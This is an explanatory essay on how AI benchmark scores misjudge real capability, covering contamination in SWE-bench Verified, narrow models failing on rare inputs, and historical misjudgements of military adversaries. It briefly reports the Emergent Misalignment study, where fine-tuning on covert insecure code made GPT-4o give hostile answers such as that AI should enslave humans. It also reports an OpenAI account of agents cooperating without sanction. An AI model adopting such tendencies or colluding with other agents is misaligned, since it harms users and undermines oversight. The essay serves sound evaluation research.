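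The word "explicitly" allows for an explanation between the two. Anthropic may have trained the model to find and repair flaws, or to do difficult software work with a debugger, without directly rewarding attacks. That training would have taught the model much of what an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

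Anthropic's training records could largely resolve the dispute if they showed how many tasks rewarded a working attack, including security competition exercises. Anthropic could get stronger evidence by removing those tasks, repeating the later training from the same starting point and measuring exploitation again. If the score barely changed, general improvements would be enough to explain the jump. A full repeat would be expensive, but a test on a smaller model could give a partial answer. If another developer reached the same level by training an older model on attacks, this would show that targeted training can produce the ability, but not that Anthropic used it.

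According to Epoch AI, an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in its ability in security, and the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Much of the ability therefore seems to have appeared late in development, which suggests that training after pretraining mattered a great deal, but this is consistent with both explanations.

Whichever explanation is right, anyone relying on Opus 4.6's scores would have greatly underestimated its successor. If Anthropic trained the successor on attacks, evaluators could have predicted the jump by asking about the training tasks. If it didn't, they would have had to predict how better programming and reasoning would affect a field that nobody was targeting.

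### Tendencies carry over too

Training can also change a model's tendencies, not just its capabilities, in settings very different from the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to the same questions.

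The effect seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code had almost no such effect. The team selected the questions, so the 20% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary conversation. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-4o gained any ability, since the original model could presumably have written the same hostile sentences if asked for them in a story.

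Before releasing their results, Betley and colleagues asked researchers to rate how surprising they would find each of several possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence that researchers failed to foresee the generalisation than surprise expressed afterwards, although they concern a single finding that the team already knew was striking.

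OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another unexpected tendency, unsanctioned cooperation among the company's agents, which OpenAI believes began as generalisation from training in which agents were meant to work together.

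## Where do test scores overstate what a system can do?

A test score can also overstate how well a system will do other work, because a negative transfer gap (A − E) can outweigh the elicitation gap (E − S). There are good reasons to think this is common. Benchmark makers need tasks they can grade easily, so they favour short, clearly stated problems with one right answer, and most jobs contain few of those. Developers can also study published benchmarks and train models on similar problems. Melanie Mitchell goes further in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of her NeurIPS 2025 talk, writing that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a model can do in the real world. The evidence for this is strong for some kinds of system and much weaker for others.

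### Contamination

If a question and its answer appear in a model's training data, the model may repeat the answer without being able to work it out. This contamination is hard to avoid with public benchmarks, because developers take much of their training text from the web, where people copy, discuss and solve the questions. The score is accurate for the test itself, but it can overstate how well the model would do on questions it hasn't seen.

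If a model has memorised a share c of the questions, and would solve a share p of them unaided, its score is

c + (1 − c)p

which is c(1 − p) too high. With 10% of the questions memorised, a model that would solve 80% unaided scores 82%, while one that would solve 5% scores 14.5%. The same amount of contamination therefore inflates a weak model's score much more than a strong one's.

Developers can search their training data for test questions, but exact-match searches miss paraphrases and translations. Benchmark makers can add a canary string (a unique run of characters) to their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from the training data. Outsiders, who can't see the training data, can compare a model's scores on public and private questions, or on questions written before and after its training data ends. Lower scores on the private or newer questions suggest contamination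 only if the two sets are equally hard. Outsiders can also test for memorisation by asking the model to recite a question or its official answer.

None of these methods detects what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data. Mitchell lists this among the reasons that scores overstate ability. Whether it misleads a tester depends on where the model will be used. If a company's problems also resemble those on the web, retrieval will help about as much there as it did on the benchmark.

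### Two opposite errors in SWE-bench Verified

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real repairs to public Python software. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and must write its own repair. It passes only if the new code passes tests that the model can't see. The benchmark was meant to be fair, so three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version to filter out the faulty ones.

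By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

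In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem's description never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One such problem came from a repair that had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

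On their own, these flaws make scores too low. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. (The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors looked only at problems that models often failed.) The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025. A model could score that high only by passing some of the faulty tests, which helps explain why the forecast seemed too optimistic.

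Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django, the software in question.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem on the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the official repair and 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much new detail each answer contained, and another judge checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce details of some official repairs or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of both when given only a problem's identification number.

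The two errors partly cancel out. If the 31 "almost impossible" problems are all among the 82 faulty ones, the tests might have rejected up to 51 correct repairs by GPT-5.2, lowering its score by up to 10.2 points. Memory might have raised the score by up to 6.2 points on the other 31. Both figures are upper limits for these problems, because some of the rejected repairs were presumably wrong and GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the required names. It may also have remembered answers to problems with fair tests, which would add to the inflation.

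The recitation test shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did find evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

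### Tests with the same blind spots as the training data

A system can answer almost every new question correctly and still fail at something that looks easier. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026), Aatish Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random puzzles. But it failed a puzzle that was one move from completion, and another that was already complete. Both times, it assigned its first mistake a probability of more than 97%.

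Only about one in three million random puzzles is within 20 moves of completion, so the model had probably never seen one in training, and a test of 3,000 random puzzles had about a 0.1% chance of including one. Bhatia found the weakness because he deliberately chose an unusual puzzle. A commercial model has much broader training and might not make this mistake, but any test that draws on the same source as the training data is likely to miss the same rare cases as the training data does.

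*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) discusses a neural network that identifies animals in pictures from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras. Its developers trained it on more than 3 million images from 18 American studies. Its accuracy was about 97% on images from the same studies but fell to as low as 36% on other collections from the same region.

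The scenery in the images is one likely cause. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, the 2020 study behind those figures, explains that most such models use the whole image, including the background. A network that has mostly seen deer in one clearing may identify them partly by recognising the clearing.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that nearly all current measures of how well vision models transfer are severely misleading outside tightly controlled uses. Their examples don't support a claim that strong, because the 36% was the worst result and the network is several years old. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a systematic review of AI for camera traps, reports that the evidence still conflicts, with some studies finding steep losses at new locations and others finding acceptable transfer after training on many sites. O'Shea-Wheller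 and Murray also say the problem extends well beyond vision, but their evidence comes almost entirely from images.

They advise researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions in which they expect a model to work, and users to test the model on their own labelled data. Such a test works well for an ecologist who already has photographs from the new site, but it can't help with an unanticipated setting, because nobody has collected data from it.

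Sometimes there are no known answers to check a system's predictions against. In *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025), Rachel Thomas describes a language model that its makers trained and tested on 22 million enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions), then used to predict what 450 unknown enzymes do. The model had done well on known enzymes, and the results appeared in *Nature Communications* and attracted a lot of attention. Someone then checked the predictions for the unknown enzymes closely and found many errors.

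### Unfamiliar games

Language models have much broader training than a network that sorts photographs, so a fairer test of the pessimistic view is whether they can learn something new. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue that language models mostly can't. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as predicting "almost certain failure" for a language model facing a game it has not seen.

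NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises the limits of three kinds of game-playing system. Systems that learn by reinforcement can become superhuman at a game after millions of rounds of practice, but a change in the colours or positions on the screen can ruin their play. Chess programs look ahead by simulating possible moves, but most video games don't provide the fast, accurate simulation this requires. Language models sometimes do well at famous games, but they usually rely on software built for each game to interpret the screen and manage memory, and they do much worse without it.

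Togelius and his colleagues argue that models do well at programming because it resembles a game with clear rules and immediate feedback, and because models have had an enormous amount of practice at it. If this is right, high programming scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle work with unfamiliar rules. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* points out that a model can write a playable game from a single prompt but be unable to play one.

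*AI GameStore*, by Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), provides the best measurement of this. They used a language model to make simple versions of 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam, and people checked and corrected the results. They keep 90 of the games private. Each of 106 people played ten games, for two minutes per game and without practice, and seven models from 2025 played all 100. The best model averaged 8.5% of the median human score. All the models took at least 12 times as long as people did.

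The 8.5% depends heavily on the method of averaging. Ying and colleagues used the geometric mean, which a few very low scores can pull down sharply, and counted anything below 1% of the human score as 1%. A model that scored 30% on two thirds of the games and 1% on the rest would have a geometric mean of 9.7% but an ordinary average of about 20%. The actual results were roughly similar to this example. Models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and scored between 10% and 30% of the human level on most of the others.

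The harness may also have held the models back. It paused the game every second while the model looked at recent screenshots and chose its actions for the next second, so the model couldn't react to anything that happened during that second. But the models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out the rules, which suggests that slow reactions were only part of the problem.

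Epoch AI tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a card game that doesn't require quick reactions. The models played part of the game up to 30 times, with the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch told them that only the last fifth of their games would count, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement and stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21. Mastering the game can take a person dozens of attempts, so the gap to the expert isn't surprising. The lack of any improvement is better evidence for Togelius's view, because an unfamiliar job would require learning from experience.

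"Almost certain failure" is nevertheless too strong for the newest models. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person. Togelius and his colleagues have a much harder challenge in mind, playing any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store after no more practice than a human needs. Success at small puzzle games doesn't show that a model could do this.

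### From written answers to laboratory work

The model o3 had outscored most virologists on a written test. But in the biology trial that surprised forecasters, novices who could use language models, including o3, completed the core practical tasks no more often than those with only the internet.

The novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) received no procedure and no training on the equipment, and they had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

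The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although this difference could be due to chance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

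Hong and colleagues think the benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to novices. Experts write the questions in technical language, and they can spot a bad answer or ask a better follow-up question, which novices often can't do. Some of the work also depends on seeing and handling things, which may be why both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also made mistakes of their own, frequently suggesting the wrong sequences and materials when participants had to join pieces of DNA.

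The trial may also understate what novices could achieve with the same models. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. However, those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so encouraging people to use them more might not have helped. Hong and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks could be too optimistic and the trial too pessimistic at the same time. They warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, especially for newer models or better tools.

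### Altered versions of familiar problems

Before trials like this existed, researchers often looked for inflated scores by altering well-known problems. If a model has a general skill, it should do about as well as before when the changes make no difference to people. Besides shuffling the alphabet in their letter puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell replaced letters with symbols such as % and &. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by researchers at Apple, changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and found lower scores, with much larger drops when the problems also contained an irrelevant remark.

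Replies to such studies often identified an obstacle in the test, such as the counting that shuffled alphabets require or the unsolvable puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In the arithmetic problems, it might have been reasonable for a model to use every detail, since every detail usually matters in school exercises. The failures were still real, and office documents can contain irrelevant remarks too, but they didn't justify the broad conclusion that language models can't reason.

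Later models have also beaten many of the scores. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Its designer kept some puzzles secret so that systems couldn't memorise them. An early version of o3 scored 87.5% at a cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle, and by September 2026 ARC Prize listed several models at 98.5%.

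High accuracy doesn't show how a model reached its answers, so Mitchell's group asked o3 and two other reasoning models to solve a simpler version of the puzzles and state the rule. When the models' answers were right, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the remaining cases, the stated rule either didn't fit the examples or fitted them through a shortcut the designer hadn't intended. A model that really uses such a shortcut will fail on puzzles where the intended rule gives a different answer. But a stated rule is imperfect evidence, because a model could apply one rule and describe another.

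### When is each error more likely?

The largest and clearest overestimates come from systems with narrow training, such as the camera-trap network and Bhatia's puzzle solver. A small change in the input can take such a system outside what it has learned. Language models have broader training, so a low score on an unfamiliar format is weaker evidence of inability, but their progress is uneven. The AI Security Institute has said that newer models do worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. Some of those reversals will be due to chance. If two models each have an even chance of solving a task and make five attempts, the newer one will have fewer successes 38% of the time. Even so, a higher average doesn't guarantee better performance on every task.

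Whether a test score overstates or understates a system's ability often depends on feedback. When an agent can check its own work, as in software repair, a test that allows only one attempt or a small token budget will probably understate its ability. A novice growing cells may not find out for days that they are dying, and may not know which step went wrong, so a high score on written questions about cell culture will overstate how useful a model is to them. Scores also overstate the usefulness of advice that nobody checks, because one confident mistake can undo the value of many good answers.

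Public tasks tend to inflate scores through contamination and training on similar problems. Private tasks reduce contamination, but a developer can still train on the same kind of work without seeing the questions. Faulty grading affects both public and private tests, and it matters most near the top of the scale, where the faulty problems may be almost the only ones a strong model still fails. If scores level off at 80%, it can mean that models already solve all the fair problems. A sudden jump past that level can mean that a model has seen the answers.

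The length of a task can lead people to overestimate or underestimate an agent. People who extrapolate from single answers to a long job will usually expect too much, because the job also requires the agent to keep track of its progress and recover from mistakes. When the test itself consists of long tasks, testers often risk underestimating the agent by stopping it too early. Both errors can occur in one evaluation. A tester might run an agent on public software problems with a tight budget, then use the score to estimate how it would do over several weeks on a company's private code. Contamination would raise the estimate and the tight budget would lower it, and the tester couldn't tell from the score alone which effect was larger.

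## What do misjudgements of human adversaries teach?

Military planners face a problem much like an evaluator's. They have to judge what an opponent could do in a war that hasn't started, using evidence from exercises, past battles and their own equipment. Inquiries and archives later reveal what each side knew, so historians can compare the judgement with what the opponent did. In the five cases below, planners or analysts relied on a limit to what an opponent could do, and the opponent found a way round it.

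### Torpedoes at Pearl Harbor

A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges before it levels out, so it needs a minimum depth of water. In *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* (1941), dated 15 February, the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations advised the commander of the US Pacific Fleet to assume a minimum of 75 feet. Pearl Harbor, the fleet's base in Hawaii, was about 45 feet deep. The office concluded that the shallow water limited the need for anti-torpedo nets there.

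The best-known recent attack seemed to fit this limit. In November 1940 British aircraft had torpedoed Italian battleships at Taranto, in water that the office believed to be 84 to 90 feet deep. But the office also mentioned that the French had put double nets around their battleship Richelieu at Dakar, in very shallow water. British aircraft had attacked the ship there with torpedoes in July 1940, where the chart showed a depth of only 42 feet.

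On 13 June the office withdrew the 75-foot limit in *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks* (1941), a letter to 15 naval districts with a copy to the Pacific Fleet. American and British torpedoes had now made initial dives of much less than 75 feet, and a few of those at Taranto might have been dropped in only 66 to 72 feet of water. The office warned that an anchored ship could not be assumed safe at any depth. But it added that an attack was much more likely in 60 feet or more, so a reader in Hawaii could still conclude that Pearl Harbor, which was shallower, was an improbable target.

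Japanese engineers had the trouble that the Americans expected. According to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015), torpedoes ran into the mud during Japanese exercises in 1939. In the summer of 1941, pilots tried flying at only 100 knots and a height of 10 metres, but their torpedoes still dived to about 20 metres (66 feet), twice the maximum workable depth at Pearl Harbor. Part of the problem was that a torpedo can roll as it falls. Its horizontal rudders lift the nose only if it enters the water upright. If it lands upside down, they push the nose further down.

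The engineers added two small fins, controlled by a gyroscope, that kept the torpedo from rolling. They could then set the rudders to pull the nose up as soon as the torpedo hit the water. In September's test drops the torpedoes dived to about 12 metres, and by early November most stayed within 10. In a last trial before the attack, two of three torpedoes ran properly and the third stuck in the mud.

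The Navy Court of Inquiry investigated the attack in 1944 and found that the specially designed torpedoes had done by far the greatest part of the damage to ships on 7 December (Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, 1946). It also found that the best professional opinion in the United States and Britain had been that such an attack was impracticable, and that the June letter hadn't changed the Navy's view on nets at Pearl Harbor.

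Other warnings had come earlier. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy had ranked attack by torpedo planes second among the dangers to Pearl Harbor, after bombing. Cox (2021), in *Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941*, adds that American carriers had "attacked" the base in at least four major exercises between the wars and achieved surprise every time. Many Americans nevertheless reasoned that if their own torpedoes couldn't work in the harbor's shallow water, Japan's supposedly inferior ones couldn't either.

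The conclusion that Pearl Harbor was too shallow for Japan's torpedoes was roughly right until the autumn of 1941. A test of a captured torpedo that July would have shown that it needed deeper water. The Americans' mistake was to treat the harbour's depth as lasting protection when an opponent had every reason to overcome it. Besides the depth, another argument against torpedo nets was that those available were heavy and slow to lay, and would have obstructed a crowded harbour. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, agreed to do without nets until someone developed a lighter kind.

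### The number of Enigma keys

During the Second World War, the German armed forces protected much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine that replaced each letter with another using turning rotors. Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence*, reports that the machine's manufacturer had advertised more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter. In an age of punch cards, numbers this large made the cipher seem unbreakable. Miller, in a paper that calculates the number of Enigma settings, also connects the German forces' confidence with that number.

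The reasoning is easy to reconstruct for a common wartime version of Enigma. The operator chose three rotors from five and put them in order (60 ways), set each to one of 26 positions (17,576 ways) and used a plugboard to swap ten pairs of letters (about 150 trillion ways). Together these give about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. A machine that checked a billion settings a second would need about 5,000 years to try them all.

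This calculation measures the work needed to try every setting, which is only one method of attack. A simple cipher that always replaces a given letter with the same substitute has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, over two million times as many as Enigma, yet hobbyists solve such ciphers by hand because some letters are more common than others. A cipher's security depends on how much work the easiest attack takes, and the number of keys only sets an upper limit on that.

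The Allies found several ways to do less work. Polish analysts reconstructed the wiring of the rotors in the 1930s, with help from documents that a spy had sold, and built copies of the machine. They shared their methods with the British and French before Germany invaded Poland. Analysts at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, then used phrases they expected a message to contain. German units also sent the same message in several keys, so solving it in one key gave the analysts the text for the others.

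Enigma never replaced a letter with itself, so analysts could slide an expected phrase along the encrypted message and reject any position where a letter of the phrase lined up with the same letter in the message. For a 20-letter phrase, this ruled out about 54% of the wrong positions. A machine called the Bombe then tested the rotor settings, worked out what each implied about the plugboard and rejected any that led to a contradiction. It could therefore search all of the rotor settings, about a million (60 × 17,576), without trying every arrangement of the plugboard.

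German intelligence repeatedly investigated Enigma's security during the war and concluded that the enemy could not read it regularly. The investigators blamed leaks on every other possible source, even their own radio operators. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, attributes their error to neglecting the practical mathematics of cipher machines. The warnings available to them included the Allies' capture of Enigma machines from submarines and Germany's own success in breaking other countries' codes.

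Some of their other arguments were more reasonable. Heinz Bonatz, who had led the German navy's codebreakers, still maintained in 1970 that Enigma had been secure. He argued that if the Allies had been reading it, their own signals, which his service was decrypting, would have revealed this. But the Allies hid this evidence by letting commanders act on a decrypted message only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation, could serve as a cover story.

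Better procedures and equipment did protect some Enigma messages. According to a report from November 1944, Bletchley Park was breaking 77% of air force traffic but only 18% of army traffic, partly because the army was changing its procedures. A fourth rotor had also kept the main submarine cipher unreadable for most of 1942. But the reviews gave the Germans little reason to look for the networks that most needed these improvements.

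### Egypt's smaller war

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, particularly at its airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed the intelligence failure largely on persistent faith in this assumption, which became known as the Concept.

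The Concept rested on good evidence. Israel's air force had destroyed most of Egypt's in 1967, and a well-placed Egyptian source had supplied material showing that President Anwar Sadat considered long-range weapons essential. The Concept also seemed to pass a test in the spring of 1973, when Egyptian preparations alarmed Israel's general staff but military intelligence judged war unlikely, and no war came.

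By then Sadat had changed his requirements. In October 1972 he told his commanders to prepare for war with the weapons they had. They planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip about ten kilometres deep, where anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side could protect the troops. Infantry would carry portable missiles to stop Israeli tanks, and engineers would use water pumps to cut through the high sand bank on the Israeli side. None of this required control of the air over Israel.

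Israel had warnings in the two weeks before the attack. King Hussein of Jordan met Prime Minister Golda Meir on 25 September and warned her of Syrian preparations. The families of Soviet advisers left Egypt and Syria shortly before the war, and Israel's Egyptian source reported hours beforehand that it was about to begin. Egypt had disguised its preparations as an exercise, and Israeli military intelligence took much of the activity to be one.

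The military reasoning behind the Concept was partly sound. Egypt was too weak in the air for the kind of war that Israeli analysts had in mind, and when its armour advanced beyond the protection of its missiles on 14 October, it lost more than 200 tanks in a day. But the analysts misjudged Egypt's aims, because Sadat could accept a much smaller military success if it restarted diplomacy.

### An exercise started again

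From 24 July to 15 August 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise with about 13,500 participants. It combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres and was meant to test new ways of fighting that depended on better information and faster decisions. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

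The American side expected to disrupt its opponent's communications or listen in on them. Van Riper avoided both by sending orders with motorcycle couriers. He also struck before the American fleet did, using missiles and many small boats. In the simulation, his forces sank more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers restored the ships and started again under tighter rules. Van Riper had to leave air-defence equipment exposed and could not fire on some of the aircraft bringing in American troops. He gave up his command partway through. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its report that these restrictions had eventually scripted the outcome.

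Restarting was reasonable, because thousands of troops were waiting to rehearse landings that could not go ahead without a fleet. Some critics of the simulation also thought it put the ships too close to shore and gave small boats weapons they could not have carried. If they were right, the first result overstated what a real opponent could have done. But that result was still a warning, and once the organisers had removed the methods that worked, the American side's later success could show only how it would do against an opponent who didn't use them.

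Exercises can also exaggerate the abilities of the side that runs them. In War Room's *The Danger of Technological Surprise*, the military historian Con Crane recalls an American exercise in which a planned family of army equipment, Future Combat Systems, arrived and rescued the troops. The organisers had given it all the abilities its contractors and managers promised. The real equipment never attained those abilities, and the programme ended in 2009.

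### A plan judged too ambitious

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence and attacked Israeli towns and military bases. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. That November, Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the *New York Times* that Israeli intelligence had obtained a plan for such an attack more than a year before it happened. The document, which Israeli officials called Jericho Wall, described a rocket barrage, drones to disable the border's cameras and automated guns, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider.

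Israeli officials considered the plan too difficult for Hamas to carry out. Its earlier raids had been much smaller, and since 2021 an underground barrier against tunnels, along with sensors and remotely operated weapons, had protected the border. An inquiry published by the Israeli military in February 2025 found that the military's worst-case scenario had been an invasion at up to eight points, whereas Hamas used more than 60 routes.

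The attackers used familiar weapons, simple drones and explosives, and attacked in many places at once the equipment that let a few soldiers guard a long border. The barrier had made tunnels less useful, but it protected much less well against people who disabled the cameras and then went through the fence.

In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence service warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched an attack plan that Israeli intelligence already had. A more senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Analysts discounted the plan because they doubted that Hamas could carry it out, and because most of the leadership believed that Hamas didn't want a major war. Since they had a description of the unfamiliar method, the failure can't have happened because nobody had thought of it.

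### What the cases share

In each case, analysts knew that certain methods would fail and concluded that the opponent would fail too. Ordinary aerial torpedoes could not work in 45 feet of water, nobody could try every Enigma setting, and Egypt could not defeat Israel's air force. These claims were all true or nearly true, but the conclusion also depended on the opponent using only those methods and wanting only what the analysts expected. The analysts had much less evidence for that.

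Reviewers would have learned more by asking what the opponent would have to change for the limit to fail. At Pearl Harbor the answer was a torpedo that dived about half as deep as Japan's did in the summer of 1941. That was a specific engineering problem, and the revised advice of June showed that American and British designers were already making progress on it. A German recount of the settings or a more accurate American measurement of the harbour would have added evidence about the familiar methods and made the reviewers more certain, but it would not have revealed the gap in the argument.

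Opponents also have a reason to look for the limits that the other side trusts, because defenders protect those places least. Pearl Harbor had no torpedo nets partly because the Navy considered the water too shallow. A way to make torpedoes work in shallow water was therefore more useful to Japan there than in a harbour with nets.

Some cases fit this pattern better than others. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) list four conditions that contribute to surprise. An attacker may disguise its plans, observers may assume that an event can't or won't happen, leaders may be busy with something else, and organisations may fail to pass on what they know. Only the second involves underestimating what an adversary can do, and it also covers mistakes about what the adversary intends.

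Pearl Harbor had several of these causes. Kimmel's advisers recognised that Japan could launch a surprise long-range bombing attack, but they thought it wouldn't, because attacking American territory would unite a divided public in favour of war. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute therefore treats the disaster as a misjudgement of Japan's intentions rather than its capabilities. Kimmel also never received decoded Japanese diplomatic messages that, in Cox's view, would have alerted him. The belief about shallow water helps explain why the attack did so much damage, but not why it came as a surprise.

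Precautions also compete with one another. Kimmel had 69 naval patrol aircraft, too few crews and spare parts to keep them all flying, and orders to prepare for an offensive war. The Navy considered barrage balloons, which would have obstructed American aircraft, and smoke, which the wind would have blown away. Telling Kimmel only that every assumed limit might be wrong would not have helped him choose between nets, patrols and more anti-aircraft guns.

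### Opponents who were weaker than expected

Several of the best-known intelligence failures since 1945 were overestimates of an adversary, and some followed earlier underestimates of the same country. So the lesson is probably not just that people underestimate their opponents.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence expected it. In November 1950 its MiG-15 jet fighters appeared over Korea, and within a year they had forced American bombers to stop flying daytime missions. War Room attributes the shock to a belief that the Soviet Union and its allies did not know how to build such aircraft. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

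After Sputnik, American politicians and some intelligence agencies feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In June 1961, American intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. By September, with better satellite photographs, it had reduced the estimate to 10 to 25, and the real number was even lower. Officials had seen that Soviet engineers could build such a missile and had assumed that Soviet factories were producing it in large numbers.

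In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, had practised deception and had repeatedly obstructed United Nations inspectors. Analysts were also reluctant to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt again because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 war that its nuclear programme was further advanced than analysts had believed. After the invasion of 2003, American forces found no evidence of the programmes.

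German reviewers took a lack of visible evidence as a sign that nobody had broken Enigma. American analysts made the opposite argument about Iraq, attributing a lack of evidence to its skill at hiding things. Both groups could make almost any observation fit their conclusion. A reviewer who accepts that opponents hide their abilities therefore still has to say what evidence would show that an ability is absent.

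Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American intelligence correctly warned of the attack, but many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Russia had more aircraft, tanks and missiles, and its recent modernisation had impressed foreign observers. But its forces failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area around it within six weeks. Part of the error was that most observers, as Langan Riekhof and Lin point out, had overlooked how much Ukraine had prepared since Russia's first invasion in 2014.

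Counting weapons misled observers in 2022, much as high benchmark scores can mislead a company buying an AI system. A missile or tank performs at a certain level under good conditions, but an army has to supply it, repair it and coordinate it with thousands of others.

Defenders can both underestimate and overestimate an adversary in a single attack. At Pearl Harbor, Japan used two unfamiliar methods, shallow-running torpedoes and midget submarines. The submarines achieved nothing, according to the Navy court's report in the hearings of the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack. A warning in November 1941 that Japan would try something new would have been right about both methods, but it wouldn't have shown which one was dangerous.

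### Why a list of surprises gives no rate

The five main cases can show that a mistake is possible and how it happens, but not how often people make it. As with failed forecasts about AI, people choose which cases to write about after they know the outcome. In military history, many judgements about what an opponent can't do are also never tested.

Suppose a country's analysts make 1,000 judgements that an opponent can't do something. The opponent attempts 50 of these things and succeeds in 10. Historians write about the 10 successes, so readers see only cases where the analysts were wrong. The analysts were wrong in 20% of the cases the opponent tested and in at least 1% of all cases, but nobody knows how many of the other 950 judgements were correct. Historians could have written the same 10 accounts if the analysts had made only 20 judgements and got 10 wrong.

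The 20% isn't a fair estimate for the untested cases either. Opponents usually attempt things they think have a good chance of success, so the judgements they test are more likely to be wrong than the rest. But an opponent may also have an ability and never use it, and the mistake of underestimating it would probably leave no trace outside the opponent's archives.

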